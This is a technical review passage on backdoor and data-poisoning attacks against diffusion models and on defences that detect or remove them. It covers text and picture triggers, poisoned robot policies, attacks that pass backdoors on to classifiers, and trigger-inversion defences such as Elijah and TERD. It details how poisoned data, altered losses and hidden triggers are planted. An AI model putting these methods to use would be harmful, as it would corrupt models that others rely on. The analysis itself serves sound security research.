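The mix of corrupted outputs depends on the poison rate. At 1%, most stamped outputs showed the right object, but from about 5%, most showed the wrong one. When Pan and colleagues changed the captions but left out the stamp, the model still drew wrong objects, now without a stamp, so false captions alone are enough to cause this error. Outputs for the other captions hardly changed. On ImageNette at a 10% poison rate, their FID was 22.9 for the clean model and both poisoned models.

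Ordinary data poisoning fails to plant a trigger in a diffusion model's noise, but these results show that it can attach the wrong images to a caption without changing the loss function. Pan and colleagues' attack is not quite a backdoor, because an ordinary request for a garbage truck activates it. A user who makes that request a few times would notice the problem. To stay hidden, the attacker would need to pair the wrong images with a word that users rarely type.

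A comparison with BadT2I, an attack that does use a hidden text trigger and also changes the loss, suggests that most of the effect comes from the poisoned data. Pan and colleagues ran BadT2I and data poisoning alone on 500 pictures of cats and dogs, aiming to generate cats with a small mark. At a poison rate of 50%, 58.4% of BadT2I's outputs were marked pictures of the wrong animal, compared with 53.2% for data poisoning alone. At 10%, the figures were 11.6% and 8.4%. BadT2I also had a slightly better FID, 13.1 to 13.2 compared with 14.9 to 15.2.

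Changing the sampler had a limited effect. On CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues replaced DDPM sampling with another stochastic sampler, which reduced the stamped pictures of wrong objects by 17.1%. A noise backdoor, by contrast, can fail completely with the wrong correction.

### Other ways to attack a text-to-image model

The caption passes through several parts of the model, and an attacker can alter any of them. The text encoder first turns it into an embedding. Attention layers inside the denoiser then multiply the embedding by weight matrices and use the results to determine what the image shows.

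*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) attacks the text encoder. The encoder learns to map a caption containing the trigger to the embedding of a different caption chosen by the attacker, so both halves of the training pair are text. The denoiser stays the same and draws whatever the embedding describes. Because the encoder learns to react to the trigger, a small character can work even if it barely affected the embedding before the attack. However, the target has to be something the model can already draw from a caption.

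BadT2I (Zhai, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attacks the denoiser, as VillanDiffusion (Chou and colleagues) does. VillanDiffusion describes its attack as the first to backdoor a text-to-image model through its prompts without modifying the text encoder, but the BadT2I preprint appeared a month earlier.

Personalisation methods teach a model a new word from a few pictures, for example so that it can draw the user's own dog. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack* (2024) uses these methods to link a trigger word to pictures of something else. The word is the input and the pictures are the output, so the attacker needs only a few images.

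*EvilEdit* (2024) needs no training images at all. It changes an attention matrix W into a new matrix W′ such that

W′ e_trigger ≈ W e_target

where e_trigger and e_target are the embeddings of the trigger and of the words for the target. A further condition keeps W′ close to W, so that other words have nearly the same effect as before. The attacker can calculate W′ directly, which is why the paper's subtitle promises a backdoor in one second.

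### When text and image triggers compete

Image-editing models take a picture and a written instruction, so an attacker can put a trigger in each. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, tested whether the two triggers reinforce each other. They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix, an editing model built on Stable Diffusion, with three pairs of picture and text triggers: a white box with "mignneko", eyeglasses with "anonymous", and a stop sign with "latte coffee". In some runs, every poisoned example contained both triggers. In others, the poisoned examples were split equally into three groups, with only the picture trigger, only the text trigger, or both. Each group made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset.

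To divide the credit between the triggers, Wang and colleagues gave each output a score v, its similarity to the target minus its similarity to the correct output. The text trigger's contribution is the average improvement it makes with and without the picture trigger:

½[v(text) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(picture)]

Across all settings, the text trigger contributed between 0.74 and 1.00 and the picture trigger between 0.004 and 0.14. The interaction between them, v(both) − v(text) − v(picture) + v(none), was always negative, so each trigger added less when the other was present than it did alone.

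We can calculate each trigger's separate effect from the reported averages. With three groups of 5%, the eyeglasses picture trigger alone raised the score by about 0.23, but it added only 0.01 when the word was already there. The white box alone raised the score by only 0.01, even though the model had seen as many examples with only the box as with only the word.

Poisoning the data with a picture trigger alone did work for Wang and colleagues, succeeding in 60.9% to 77.6% of cases, compared with 99.6% for each text trigger alone. They suggest that the text trigger produces stronger and more consistent training signals, so the network learns it first and then gains little from learning the picture trigger.

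The clean task in these experiments may also favour text. On clean examples, the model had to return the input picture unchanged, so it learned to copy everything in it, including any white box. The captions were of little use for that task, which left the text input free for the backdoor. A model trained to follow real editing instructions might use the two inputs differently.

The text trigger "anonymous" also succeeded in 99.6% of cases here, although it had failed to produce the cat on VillanDiffusion's face dataset. So a trigger word's success depends on the model and the training as well as the word.

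### Robot policies

The condition can also be what a robot observes. An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, attacked π0, an open model that receives camera images, an instruction and the state of the robot's joints, and generates a short sequence of movements. It uses flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity that leads from noise to data. With A for the correct action and τ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (action), the training input and its label are

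A_τ = τA + (1−τ)ε

velocity = A − ε

To generate an action, the program starts from random noise and follows the predicted velocity. The dataset pairs each observation with its action A, so FlowHijack can add a trigger to the observation and replace A with a malicious action A* without changing the noise.

For one joint movement with A = 0.3, ε = −0.2 and τ = 0.25, the network normally receives −0.075 and should output a velocity of 0.5. If the attacker wants no movement (A* = 0), the network receives −0.15 with the triggered observation and should output 0.2.

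An and colleagues train their backdoor with the ordinary flow-matching loss, using a different action as the label. This is much the same as label flipping, the method of earlier backdoors, although they argue that label flipping does not transfer directly to flow matching. They also use poisoned examples only for τ up to 0.4, and they add a term that keeps the size of the predicted velocity close to normal so that the robot does not move suspiciously fast. The attack succeeded about as often without that term.

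They also say that the sampler amplifies a small early error. But when an observation has a single correct action A, the exact velocity is (A − A_τ)/(1 − τ), which points to A from anywhere and would correct an early error by the end. It seems more likely that at later values of τ the network also applies what it learned about the trigger, since no clean example trains it on the correct action for a triggered observation.

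The tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks in four groups. In one version of the attack, A* was the correct action plus a constant offset. With an upside-down cup as the trigger, the robot failed in 64.4% to 100% of trials, depending on the task group. With a background cue such as a potted plant, it failed in 66.7% to 100%. Without a trigger, the backdoored model's success rate was at most 3.4 percentage points below the original model's.

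The attack success rate counts every task the robot fails while the trigger is present, whether or not it performs the malicious action. A strange object in view could make a clean model fail too, but the robot failed only about 10% of the time when the same cup stood upright or lay on its side. The control without the backdoor loss is hard to interpret because its reported attack success rate was 0% in every group, yet it failed almost 16% of ordinary tasks in the hardest group. The two rates may not count failures in the same way.

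### Models that clean images

Some classifiers use a diffusion model as a filter against adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a mistake. The filter adds some noise to a suspicious picture to drown out these changes, then removes the noise. Its input and output are both pictures.

By default, Li and colleagues stopped adding noise at step 75. On the standard schedule, the picture and any pattern stamped on it still have about 97% of their original strength at that step.

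In the DIFF2 attack, the attacker first searches for a faint pattern r that makes a substitute classifier fail. The attacker then blends r into training images x to get x_r = (1−α)x + αr, and trains the diffusion model on both x and x_r with the ordinary noise-prediction loss. During training, the correct output for a triggered image is that same image, so the model learns to preserve a pattern it should remove.

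The classifier got 81.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images wrong after a backdoored DDPM had cleaned them, compared with 11.6% after a DDPM without a backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong class, the attack succeeded 77.3% to 79.2% of the time across four samplers, two stochastic and two deterministic. One would expect such similar rates from a backdoor that leaves the noise label unchanged.

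Because DIFF2 uses the ordinary loss, it also works through data alone. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a clean DDPM on CIFAR-10 after adding triggered images to the data:

| Poison rate | Triggered images misclassified | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 79.1% | 88.9% |

At 2%, the attacker does almost as well as with full control over the training. The backdoor needs so little data partly because the trigger already harms the classifier, so the model only has to leave it in place.

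The attack becomes much harder when the input and output differ. Li and colleagues also tried an ordinary 5 × 5 patch, which does not fool the classifier. The diffusion model then has to turn the triggered picture x_r into an adversarial version x̃_r. This requires a changed label, as in BadDiffusion:

ε + (√ᾱ_t/√(1−ᾱ_t)) (x_r − x̃_r)

With this label, accuracy on clean images fell to 80.6% and training often collapsed. Li and colleagues blame the mismatch between input and output. The size of the label may also contribute, since the difference is multiplied by about 100 at the first step. The success rate for one wrong class was 73.8% with DDPM but 39.7% to 44.3% with the other three samplers. One of those three is stochastic, so the factor of two between SDE and ODE samplers cannot explain the whole drop.

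### Self-supervised, bridge and language models

Self-supervised diffusion models learn to reconstruct images from noised versions so that other programs can use the features they learn. Here too, both input and output are pictures, and *BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs an image containing a trigger, a small noisy patch, with a target image. The attacked model cuts each picture into patches and describes every patch by its principal components, the directions in which patches vary most. It then adds noise to this description and learns to recover the original. The attacker controls the loss. One term compares the principal components of the triggered image with those of the target, another compares the model's output with the target pixel by pixel, and a third spreads out the features of different images.

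One step in the published method cannot work as written. It shifts the description Z_P of the triggered image by the difference between it and the target's description Z_T:

Z_P + (Z_T − Z_P) = Z_T

The result is the target's description with no trace of the trigger, so the network would never learn to react to the trigger. The loss term that compares the two descriptions would also always be zero. But removing that term in the experiments reduced the attack success rate from 94.67% to 62.18%, so the program that produced the results presumably did something else.

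At a poison rate of 5%, *BadRSSD* reports success rates between 86.75% and 94.67%, but the backdoor reproduces the target less precisely than those rates suggest. The MSE from the target was between 0.08 and 0.18, and on CIFAR-10 the target appeared only partially at 5% poisoning and fully at 10% to 20%.

Attacks on bridge models are the most similar to the noise attacks, because the trigger is in the starting point of generation. A bridge model starts from one picture, such as a blurred photograph, and gradually turns it into another, such as the sharp version. Its training set already pairs the two pictures, so an attacker can add a pattern k to the starting picture x_1 and pair x_1 + k with a target without changing the bridge process.

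In *GoodDiffusion*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a backdoor as copy protection by swapping the roles of clean and triggered inputs. Their model restores a picture only if it contains a secret signature and otherwise produces a warning image. The training set pairs signed pictures with correct results and unsigned pictures with the warning. Qin and colleagues argue that someone with the model's weights could recover a fixed signature by optimisation, so they train a second network to give each picture a different one.

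Diffusion language models can use masking in place of Gaussian noise. During training for conversation, the program hides random words of an answer, and the network predicts them from the prompt and the remaining words. The dataset stores each prompt and its answer as an input-output pair, so an attacker could add a trigger phrase to some prompts and replace their answers without changing the masking. Putting a trigger in the starting point would be harder, because generation normally starts from the same state each time, with every word of the answer masked.

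## What an attacker must control for the backdoor to matter

After a backdoor is planted, someone has to activate it, and the output has to harm somebody other than the attacker. Meeting both conditions is hard with a noise trigger, because whoever runs the model draws the initial noise.

Three recent attacks put no trigger in the diffusion model's input. TEMPO-Diffusion trains a model to produce harmful pictures in some share of its ordinary outputs. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (InvLBA; Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) use generated pictures to plant a backdoor in a classifier later trained on them. The table shows what each kind of attack requires.

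| Attack | Control during training | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion (noise trigger) | Data and loss | Initial noise or input picture |
| TrojDiff | Data and training code | Initial noise and sampler |
| Caption triggers | Data; some attacks also change the loss or weights | Caption |
| Picture triggers in editing models and filters | Data, often also the loss | Input picture |
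| TEMPO-Diffusion | Data and loss | Nothing in the diffusion model; the classifier's input |
| Data-Chain Backdoor | Data; the fine-tuned version also changes the loss | The classifier's input |
| InvLBA | None | The program that generates the pictures, then the classifier's input |

Truong and Le argue that TooBad makes noise backdoors a realistic threat rather than a theoretical one, because it needs about a tenth of the usual poison rate and attackers can usually poison only a small part of the data. But TooBad uses VillanDiffusion's noising process, which requires control of the training, and an attacker with that control can choose any poison rate. A low rate may make the backdoor quicker to plant and harder to notice, but the attacker still has to get the trigger into the noise.

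### The objection to noise triggers

*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken et al.) argues that noise backdoors "have little practical value" because an attacker cannot access the initial noise on a victim's machine.

Ordinary noise will not contain the trigger by accident. Suppose the trigger is a white square of 14 × 14 pixels, which adds 1 to each of 588 noise values. The average of 588 ordinary values has a standard deviation of 0.041, so the trigger shifts that average by 24 standard deviations. An attacker could look for a seed (the number from which a computer generates its noise) that produces something like the trigger, and recommend it to other users. But even the best of a billion seeds would produce noise with an average of only about 0.25 inside the square.

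An attacker can set the noise directly by tampering with software. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the victim installs a malicious package that replaces the random number function. The attacker guesses a prompt, generates a picture with it in advance and saves the noise. When the victim uses that prompt, the package supplies the saved noise. Three versions of Stable Diffusion then reproduced the attacker's picture with a structural similarity of 1.00. With other prompts, the similarity was 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for ordinary random noise.

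This only partly answers the objection, because You and colleagues tested only clean models. An attacker with this much access can already control a clean model's output for an expected prompt. A backdoor might add a target that the clean model cannot draw.

The proposed defence draws noise from a quantum device and passes it to the model through an existing software setting called "latents". The same setting would accept noise containing a trigger. If a hosted service let customers use it, an attacker could activate a backdoor there, but they would only receive a target picture they already had. This might embarrass the service or prove where its model came from, but it would not change what other customers receive.

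### Triggers in an input picture

Repair and editing models are easier to attack because the user supplies a picture, which can contain the trigger. BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion both produced their targets in repair tests when the damaged picture contained a stop sign. BadDiffusion measured the quality of the repairs but gave no success rate for the triggered pictures, so VillanDiffusion's low errors are stronger evidence.

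The attacker still has to get the trigger into the victim's picture, and a stop sign pasted onto a photograph is easy to see. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) trained a small network to make a different faint pattern for each picture, and limited how much any pixel could change. They alternated between training this network to make patterns that produce the target and training the diffusion model on clean and triggered pictures. When the model is used to repair a picture, the pattern stays outside the blank area because any mark inside it would be obvious. The model should then produce the target whatever text instruction the user gives. The attack in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) instead hides the trigger with an existing watermarking program.

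An attacker could hide a trigger in an ordinary-looking photograph, publish it, and wait for someone to edit it, but the attack would work only if that person used the backdoored model. The threat is more serious when the attacker normally supplies the input, as with filters that clean suspicious pictures before they reach a classifier. The attacker can then submit a triggered picture directly, without access to the operator's noise.

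### Publishers, insiders and fine-tuning services

Truong and Le name three possible attackers: malicious publishers of models, insiders, and companies that fine-tune models for others. All three could plant a backdoor, but someone must also put the trigger into the noise. A publisher doesn't control the noise once a user downloads the model. A fine-tuning company that also hosts the model does, but it could send customers a false picture without any backdoor. A backdoor is more useful to an insider, because one planted during training could remain after they lose access to the training system. They would still need a way to submit triggered noise later.

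Chou and colleagues defend the publisher scenario by pointing to Waifu Diffusion, a public model that a third party fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. It shows that people publish modified models for others to download, but it is not an example of a backdoor. In the experiments with BadDiffusion, TEMPO-Diffusion and Data-Chain Backdoor, the researchers backdoored the models themselves. These experiments show that such attacks can work, but not how often anyone has tried one outside research.

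### Triggers as ownership marks

A model's owner can use a backdoor to prove that someone has copied the model. In the usual procedure, which *Cert-LAS* (2026) describes for text-to-image models, the owner sends prompts containing a secret trigger to the suspect model and checks whether the outputs contain the expected mark. Getting the trigger into a prompt is much less of a problem here than in an attack, because the owner knows the trigger and sends the prompts.

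A noise trigger is still a poor ownership mark if the suspect model is behind a website that accepts only text or pictures, because the owner would need the weights or a service that accepts custom noise to test it. Li, Ma and Cheng propose their picture trigger as an ownership mark for editing models, which the owner can test by uploading a picture. A copier may also try to remove the mark, and *Cert-LAS* warns that changes to a model's weights, deliberate or not, can make such checks much less reliable.

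### Harmful pictures without a trigger in the noise

TEMPO-Diffusion considers an attacker who has no influence over generation. The victim downloads a model to make extra training pictures for a classifier, such as one that recognizes traffic signs. The model takes a class label and fills in the blank part of a picture. For one class, called the victim class, some of the completed pictures contain a mark chosen by the attacker.

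During training, Aiken and colleagues add a small trigger to the noise for every class. The model learns to ignore the trigger for most classes, but for the victim class it learns to produce a picture with an 8 × 8 magenta square. In the main experiments, the trigger is 4 × 4 pixels and appears only between steps 750 and 250. At noisier steps, the training target is the normal picture, so generation should begin as it would in a clean model.

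The experiments covered three versions of the backdoor. In the one-to-one version, the marked picture shows a specific other class. In the same-class version, it shows the correct class with the square added. In the all-to-one version, it can show any class. The datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CALISA (a new set of Canadian and American traffic signs). The table gives the share of victim-class pictures that contained the backdoor when generation started from ordinary noise, and the attack success rate on classifiers trained on the generated pictures.

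| Dataset and version | Backdoor share, DDPM | Backdoor share, DDIM | Classifier ASR, DDPM | Classifier ASR, DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 28.5% | 18.0% | 90.6% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same-class | 8.8% | 10.2% | 96.5% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 15.0% | 11.7% | 95.0% | 69.4% |
| GTSRB, one-to-one | 22.3% | 21.9% | 80.3% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5% | 10.9% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
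| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2% | 7.8% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% | 3.9% | 100% | 53.8% |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7% | 13.3% | 64.4% | 28.6% |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4% | 14.8% | 86.9% | 96.5% |

With these two samplers, at most 0.3% of pictures from other classes contained the backdoor when generation started from ordinary noise. The classifier can learn from very few examples. In the CALISA test with a 100% success rate, a share of 2.7% means about 27 marked pictures among 40,000. Accuracy on clean test pictures was at most 4.7 percentage points lower than with unpoisoned training pictures. (The text of the paper gives a loss of about 12% on CIFAR-10, which does not match its table.)

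In the one-to-one version, the classifier was supposed to misread images with the square only when they belonged to one class, but it also misread other classes with the square. Aiken and colleagues conclude that this version is not yet suitable for such targeted attacks.

An attacker can reportedly determine how often the backdoor appears, and trigger size affects the rate. On GTSRB, a 4 × 4 trigger produced the backdoor in about 15% of victim-class pictures, and an 8 × 8 trigger produced it in about 1%. But the same trigger settings gave rates from 2.7% to 28.5% across the experiments in the table, so an attacker would have to measure the rate and adjust the training.

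These rates probably arise because the network cannot reliably distinguish triggered noise from ordinary noise when the trigger is small, so it sometimes treats ordinary noise as triggered. With DDPM on CIFAR-10, adding the trigger to the initial noise raised the one-to-one rate only from 28.5% to 29.7%. Chance resemblance to the trigger cannot explain the rates. If a 4 × 4 trigger adds 1 to each of its 48 noise values, those values would average 1 or more in ordinary noise only about twice in a trillion draws.

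This suggests a simpler attack. Someone could put marked pictures in the dataset under the victim class's label and train with the ordinary loss, as Pan and colleagues did with garbage trucks. The share of marked pictures in the model's output for that class should then roughly match their share of the class's training data. *TEMPO-Diffusion* does not compare its method with this one, so the altered noise may be unnecessary.

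A user who looked through the pictures would probably notice magenta squares in a tenth of them. Aiken and colleagues chose magenta so that a program could easily count the squares, and they say a real attacker could use a subtler mark.

### Passing a backdoor on to a classifier

Data-Chain Backdoor uses a subtler trigger and correct labels. Lu and colleagues add a faint trigger to training pictures of one class and train the diffusion model with its ordinary conditional loss. The model then reproduces the trigger whenever someone requests that class. A classifier trained on these generated pictures learns to associate the trigger with the class, so an attacker can make it misclassify a picture of something else by adding the trigger.

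In the CIFAR-10 tests, half of the classifier's training data was real and half was generated. A trigger of faint stripes had a 99.6% success rate when it appeared in every target-class image used to train the diffusion model. Putting the same trigger directly into a classifier's real training data gave 96.8%. More detailed triggers were less effective after passing through the diffusion model, and the success rate of one called Narcissus fell from 98.8% to 63.3%. The diffusion model's FID stayed between 8.99 and 9.47, compared with 9.03 without a backdoor.

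The attack was less reliable when only half of the target-class pictures contained the trigger, because the model then reproduced the trigger less consistently. Success rates ranged from 14.1% to 76.3%. Someone who can only add a few pictures to a large public dataset would therefore have more trouble than someone who supplies the whole dataset.

Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute, but the attack is harder. Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion only on triggered pictures of golf balls, using a detailed trigger called COMBAT. The classifier's attack success rate was 2.5%, and the FID was 79.21. The trigger had spread to other classes, and the compression in a latent diffusion model tends to blur fine patterns. The researchers then added clean pictures of the other classes, made the trigger smoother, and added loss terms that push clean and triggered outputs apart.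 These changes raised the success rate to 46.5% and reduced the FID to 24.84.

Most of the improvement remained without the extra loss terms, with a success rate of 38.7%, so an attacker who could only provide the fine-tuning data might achieve much of the same effect. The comparison with training from scratch is less clear. For the smoother trigger, Lu and colleagues report success rates of 46.5% after fine-tuning and 51.6% after training from scratch, but they made the test trigger two and a half times as strong for the fine-tuned model.

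The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether such attacks also work with flow-based generators. The basic method should carry over, since it only needs a model that reproduces its labelled training images, but the trigger might survive generation better or worse than in diffusion models.

InvLBA leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged, so the attacker must control the program that generates the training pictures. Xiang and colleagues compress a real picture with Stable Diffusion's encoder, add noise to get z_t, and change it to

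z′_t = (1 + w) z_t + b

They train w and b so that a separate classifier assigns the resulting picture to the target class. To make poisoned pictures, they limit how far z′_t can move from z_t and then finish generation as usual, and the later denoising steps help hide the change. They apply the change only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so the labels remain correct.

The six test datasets were small, and the program generated four new pictures for each real one. When 20% of the target class was poisoned, the attack's success rate ranged from 39.9% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98.3% on CIFAR-10. It averaged 71.7%, compared with 25.3% for the best earlier method. Twenty people tried to pick the one poisoned picture out of five and were wrong 80.2% of the time, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing. Neural Cleanse, a standard check for backdoored classifiers,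 did not detect the attack in either this study or the one by Lu and colleagues.

The success rate may overstate how much the classifier learned from the poisoned pictures. Xiang and colleagues train the trigger to push a classifier towards the target class, so it could also fool a classifier that has never seen a poisoned picture. Their main comparison does not test the trigger on such a classifier. The trigger also acts on the compressed picture, so an attacker would presumably have to run each test picture through Stable Diffusion to add it. That is possible with an uploaded file but much harder with an object in front of a camera.

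## Recovering the trigger from the shift it causes

Someone who downloads a diffusion model usually doesn't know which pattern, if any, would activate a backdoor in it. In trigger inversion, the defender searches for this pattern by optimisation, starting from random values and adjusting them until the model responds as a backdoored one should. The defender can use the resulting candidate trigger to decide whether the model has a backdoor and, if it does, try to remove it.

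Trigger recovery began with classifiers. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images from other classes to that class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, that pattern is probably a trigger. As An and colleagues point out, this search needs a list of classes and clean images to stamp. A model that turns noise into images has neither, and the backdoor's target could be any image.

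Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), another classifier defence, assumes that disturbing a backdoored classifier's weights in the right way makes it collapse to the attacker's class. Chou and colleagues tested whether disturbing their BadDiffusion models in this way would make them generate the target. They write that the error in the recovered target "explodes" when the learning rate rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, but at a 5% poison rate, the error after five epochs was only 0.163 at the higher learning rate, compared with 0.106 at the lower one.

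ANP still did not work as a detector. At the lower learning rate, the error fell to 0.030 in the third epoch and then rose again, and only someone who already had the target image would have known when to stop. Five of the six runs, which covered three poison rates and these two learning rates, ended with an error of exactly 0.106. Images from one of these five show that the output had turned black.

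### How the trigger changes the network's output

Attacks that put a trigger in the noise share a weakness. The trigger makes up much of the input when generation starts and must be gone by the end, so the network has to respond to it predictably at every step. In BadDiffusion, the correct output at t = T is the noise plus about half of the stamped image r. Averaging the output over many noise samples cancels the noise and leaves about half of the trigger.

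A clean model's average output, by contrast, should shift by the whole of any pattern added to its input. At t = T, the training image makes up only about 0.6% of the input, so the best possible denoiser treats nearly everything it receives as noise, including the added pattern. The table shows the correct averages at t = T for one pixel where the trigger is −0.5.

| Model | Average input | Average correct output |
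|---|---|---|
| Clean model, same pattern added | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| BadDiffusion | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| TrojDiff, γ = 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion for deterministic samplers | −0.5 | −0.5 |

BadDiffusion's output is missing half of the trigger and TrojDiff's is missing all of it, so a defender can search for the missing part. VillanDiffusion's output matches a clean model's at this step. Its accuracy may be the only remaining clue, because the network has trained on noise containing its own trigger and may respond erratically to other patterns.

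### Elijah

An and colleagues used this shift in Elijah, the first defence to recover triggers from diffusion models. They assume that a trigger τ moves the average input at step t by λ_t τ, and that the network has to pass on a proportional shift:

E[ε_θ(x_t + λ_t τ, t)] − E[ε_θ(x_t, t)] = λ_{t−1} τ

The averages are over clean inputs x_t. The second one is close to zero, because the network predicts noise. At most steps the defender would have to run the sampler to obtain x_t, but at t = T it is ordinary noise and λ_T is 1. The condition then gives a simple loss:

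L(τ) = ‖E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

An and colleagues tried values of λ between 0 and 1 on some of their models and found that 0.5 gave the best detection. BadDiffusion's training label implies the same value. However, the loss is also almost zero in any model when τ is zero, and nothing in the formula prevents the search from ending there. The search starts τ at random values between 0 and 1, so it has to settle on a real trigger before τ drifts to zero.

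The defender then adds the recovered τ to fresh noise, generates 16 images and calculates two numbers. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of images, which should be low if they all show the target. The total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and tends to be high when a clean model receives an unfamiliar pattern and produces noisy images.

If a defender has both clean models and models with some other backdoor, they can train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on the two numbers. If the defender has only clean models, they set a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of those models.

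An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering all three attacks and 13 samplers. The random forest classified 98% of models correctly in the TrojDiff tests and 100% in the others. The thresholds classified between 92% and 100% correctly. The range of samplers is probably narrower than it looks, since the eleven deterministic ones share only three values for the change in FID. VillanDiffusion's tables contain similar duplicates.

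To remove a backdoor, Elijah trains the model to treat triggered noise like ordinary noise. With ε_f for the output of a frozen copy of the model, the loss is

‖ε_θ(ε + τ, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + ‖ε_θ(ε, T) − ε_f(ε, T)‖ + ordinary noise-prediction loss

The first term cancels the response to the trigger, and the second preserves the response to ordinary noise. These two terms alone disabled the true trigger within 20 updates, but a new search found a different trigger that still produced the target. An and colleagues therefore added the ordinary training loss, using 10% of the clean training data. Images generated by the backdoored model worked equally well, so a defender needs the weights but no real images. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left the attack success rate near 100%, while Elijah reduced it to zero within five epochs.

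Removal raised FID by 3% on average, but this average includes latent diffusion models, whose FID fell by 31%. Across the other six groups, FID rose by 8.5% on average. The rise reached 17% for score-based models and for VillanDiffusion models with deterministic samplers.

Surprisingly, training on the trigger only at t = T is enough. The ancestral sampler multiplies the network's output at that step by about 0.02, so a different output there hardly changes the sample. The training must also change how the network responds to the trigger at later steps, which is plausible because all steps use the same weights.

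An and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about Elijah. This attacker trains the step t = T only on clean examples and introduces the shift from the next step onwards. They report that this attack failed. In principle, though, a network could respond normally at t = T and still turn the triggered noise into the target, because a single ordinary step leaves the trigger almost unchanged.

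Later tests found Elijah much less reliable. Three teams reran it as a baseline for newer defences: Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) for TERD, Jiang and colleagues for Diff-Cleanse, and Truong and Le (2025) for PureDiffusion. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 models that Elijah classified correctly in each test. The figures for Mo and colleagues combine their separate results for clean and backdoored models.

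| Attack | An and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Mo and colleagues | Truong and Le, usual triggers | Truong and Le, harder triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 100% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 33% |
| TrojDiff | 98% | 100% | 55% | 58% | 38% |
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 62% | 35% | 28% | 28% |

The teams tested different sets of models, which probably explains part of the spread. The low scores for VillanDiffusion also fit the calculation above. With λ = 0.5, the search looks for a halved trigger in the output, which a model trained for deterministic samplers never learned to produce.

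Jiang and colleagues found that Elijah's recovered triggers activated VillanDiffusion's backdoor in only 9% of runs on CIFAR-10 and in none on faces. Detection accuracy on faces was still 100% for the models with deterministic samplers, so the detector must have relied on some other difference between clean and backdoored models. Accuracy was only 50% for the latent diffusion models.

### TERD

Elijah depends on a guess about what multiple of the trigger appears in the output, which it sets to 0.5. Mo and colleagues describe this value as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. BadDiffusion's multiple at t = T is actually about 0.5, but the broader criticism is right because the three attacks use different multiples.

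In TERD, the defender doesn't need to know the multiple. All three attacks train the network to output the noise plus m(t)r, where m(t) is unknown and r is the trigger. Take two draws of noise, ε_1 and ε_2, and let x_1 and x_2 be the noised inputs that contain them and the same trigger. Subtracting one case from the other cancels m(t)r, which leads to the loss

L(r) = ‖[ε_θ(x_1, t) − ε_1] − [ε_θ(x_2, t) − ε_2]‖ − λ‖r‖

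Here λ is a small weight that rewards larger triggers, which keeps the search away from zero. For the example pixel in a BadDiffusion model at t = T, noises of 0.2 and −0.3 have correct outputs of −0.05 and −0.55. Each output is 0.25 below its noise, so the difference between the two gaps is zero whether or not the defender knows the 0.25.

Calculating x_1 and x_2 also requires the target image, which the defender doesn't have. Mo and colleagues work around this in two stages. The first stage uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target has almost no weight, and replaces the target with random noise. After 3,000 rounds, a 10-step DDIM sampler generates an image from the rough trigger. The second stage uses this image in place of the target for another 1,000 rounds.

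The second stage also uses the least noisy 1% of steps, where x_t is nearly the target itself. (The printed formula for those steps uses the same noiseless picture for x_1 and x_2, so the two network outputs would cancel. The code presumably adds the noise.)

Mo and colleagues judge a model by its recovered trigger, because TrojDiff's target can be a whole class of varied pictures, which would mislead a test for similar outputs. For each value r_i of the trigger they calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between triggered and ordinary noise:

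d_i = ½(r_i² + γ_i² − 1 − ln γ_i²)

In BadDiffusion γ_i is 1, so this is r_i²/2. A trigger that covers the whole input gives a high average, and a small patch gives a high variance across pixels. Mo and colleagues trained a one-layer network on the average and variance from 5 clean and 50 backdoored models. In a version that needs only clean models, they used 100 and flagged any model whose average or variance was more than three standard deviations above the clean mean.

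They expect the search on a clean model to end near zero. But at t = T, the best possible clean denoiser outputs ε + r for any pattern r, so the first part of the loss is always almost zero. The check therefore depends on real networks responding erratically to patterns they were not trained on.

TERD also includes a check on the initial noise. The program compares how likely a given draw x is under N(0, I) and under N(r, γ²I), and rejects it if the second is more likely. With γ = 1, it rejects x when

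x · r > ½‖r‖²

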